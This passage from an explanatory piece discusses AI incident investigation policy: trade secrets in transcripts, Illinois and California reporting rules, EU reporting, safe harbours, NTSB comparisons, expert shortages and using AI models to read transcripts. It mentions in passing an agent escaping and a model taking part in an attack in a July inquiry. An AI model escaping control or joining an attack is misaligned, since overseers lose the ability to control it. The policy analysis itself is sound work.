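Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because a transcript can reveal how a company trains its models. The state laws address this partly by exempting incident reports from public-records requests, and Illinois lets developers require auditors to read documents on company premises without taking notes. Anthropic has shown METR's investigators confidential information under its own agreement, so investigators can get access without the information becoming public. Deciding what to publish is harder. An investigator can usually explain why an agent escaped without printing the code or the exact exploit, whereas an anonymised total protects the company but also leaves out the explanation.

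Companies may report less frankly if they fear lawsuits. As Hoefer writes, a frank report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. Illinois makes this worse by sending each report directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue a developer for breaking the act. In California, reports go to a different office, which can pass them on.

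Partial remedies exist. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice. GovAI's safe harbours go further. They need not let a negligent company escape liability by confessing, because lawmakers can protect the report without protecting the conduct. US law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in damages suits, but crash victims can still sue. An AI law could do the same and let victims use logs and witnesses, provided that it also required the developer to keep the logs.

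Expertise is the hardest of these problems to solve. Few people understand the inner workings of frontier models, and most of them work for the companies that a board would investigate. According to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The NTSB handles this problem by letting companies' experts help establish the facts while its own staff write the analysis. That arrangement could work for AI, but a board would need enough specialists of its own to notice when a company's engineers had left something out.

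AI could do some of the reading, as it did in the July inquiry, but those investigators had to use a model that had also taken part in the attack. A board could use a rival company's model, though OpenAI would probably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor's servers. Running a freely available model on the board's own computers would avoid both problems, but that model would be somewhat less capable.
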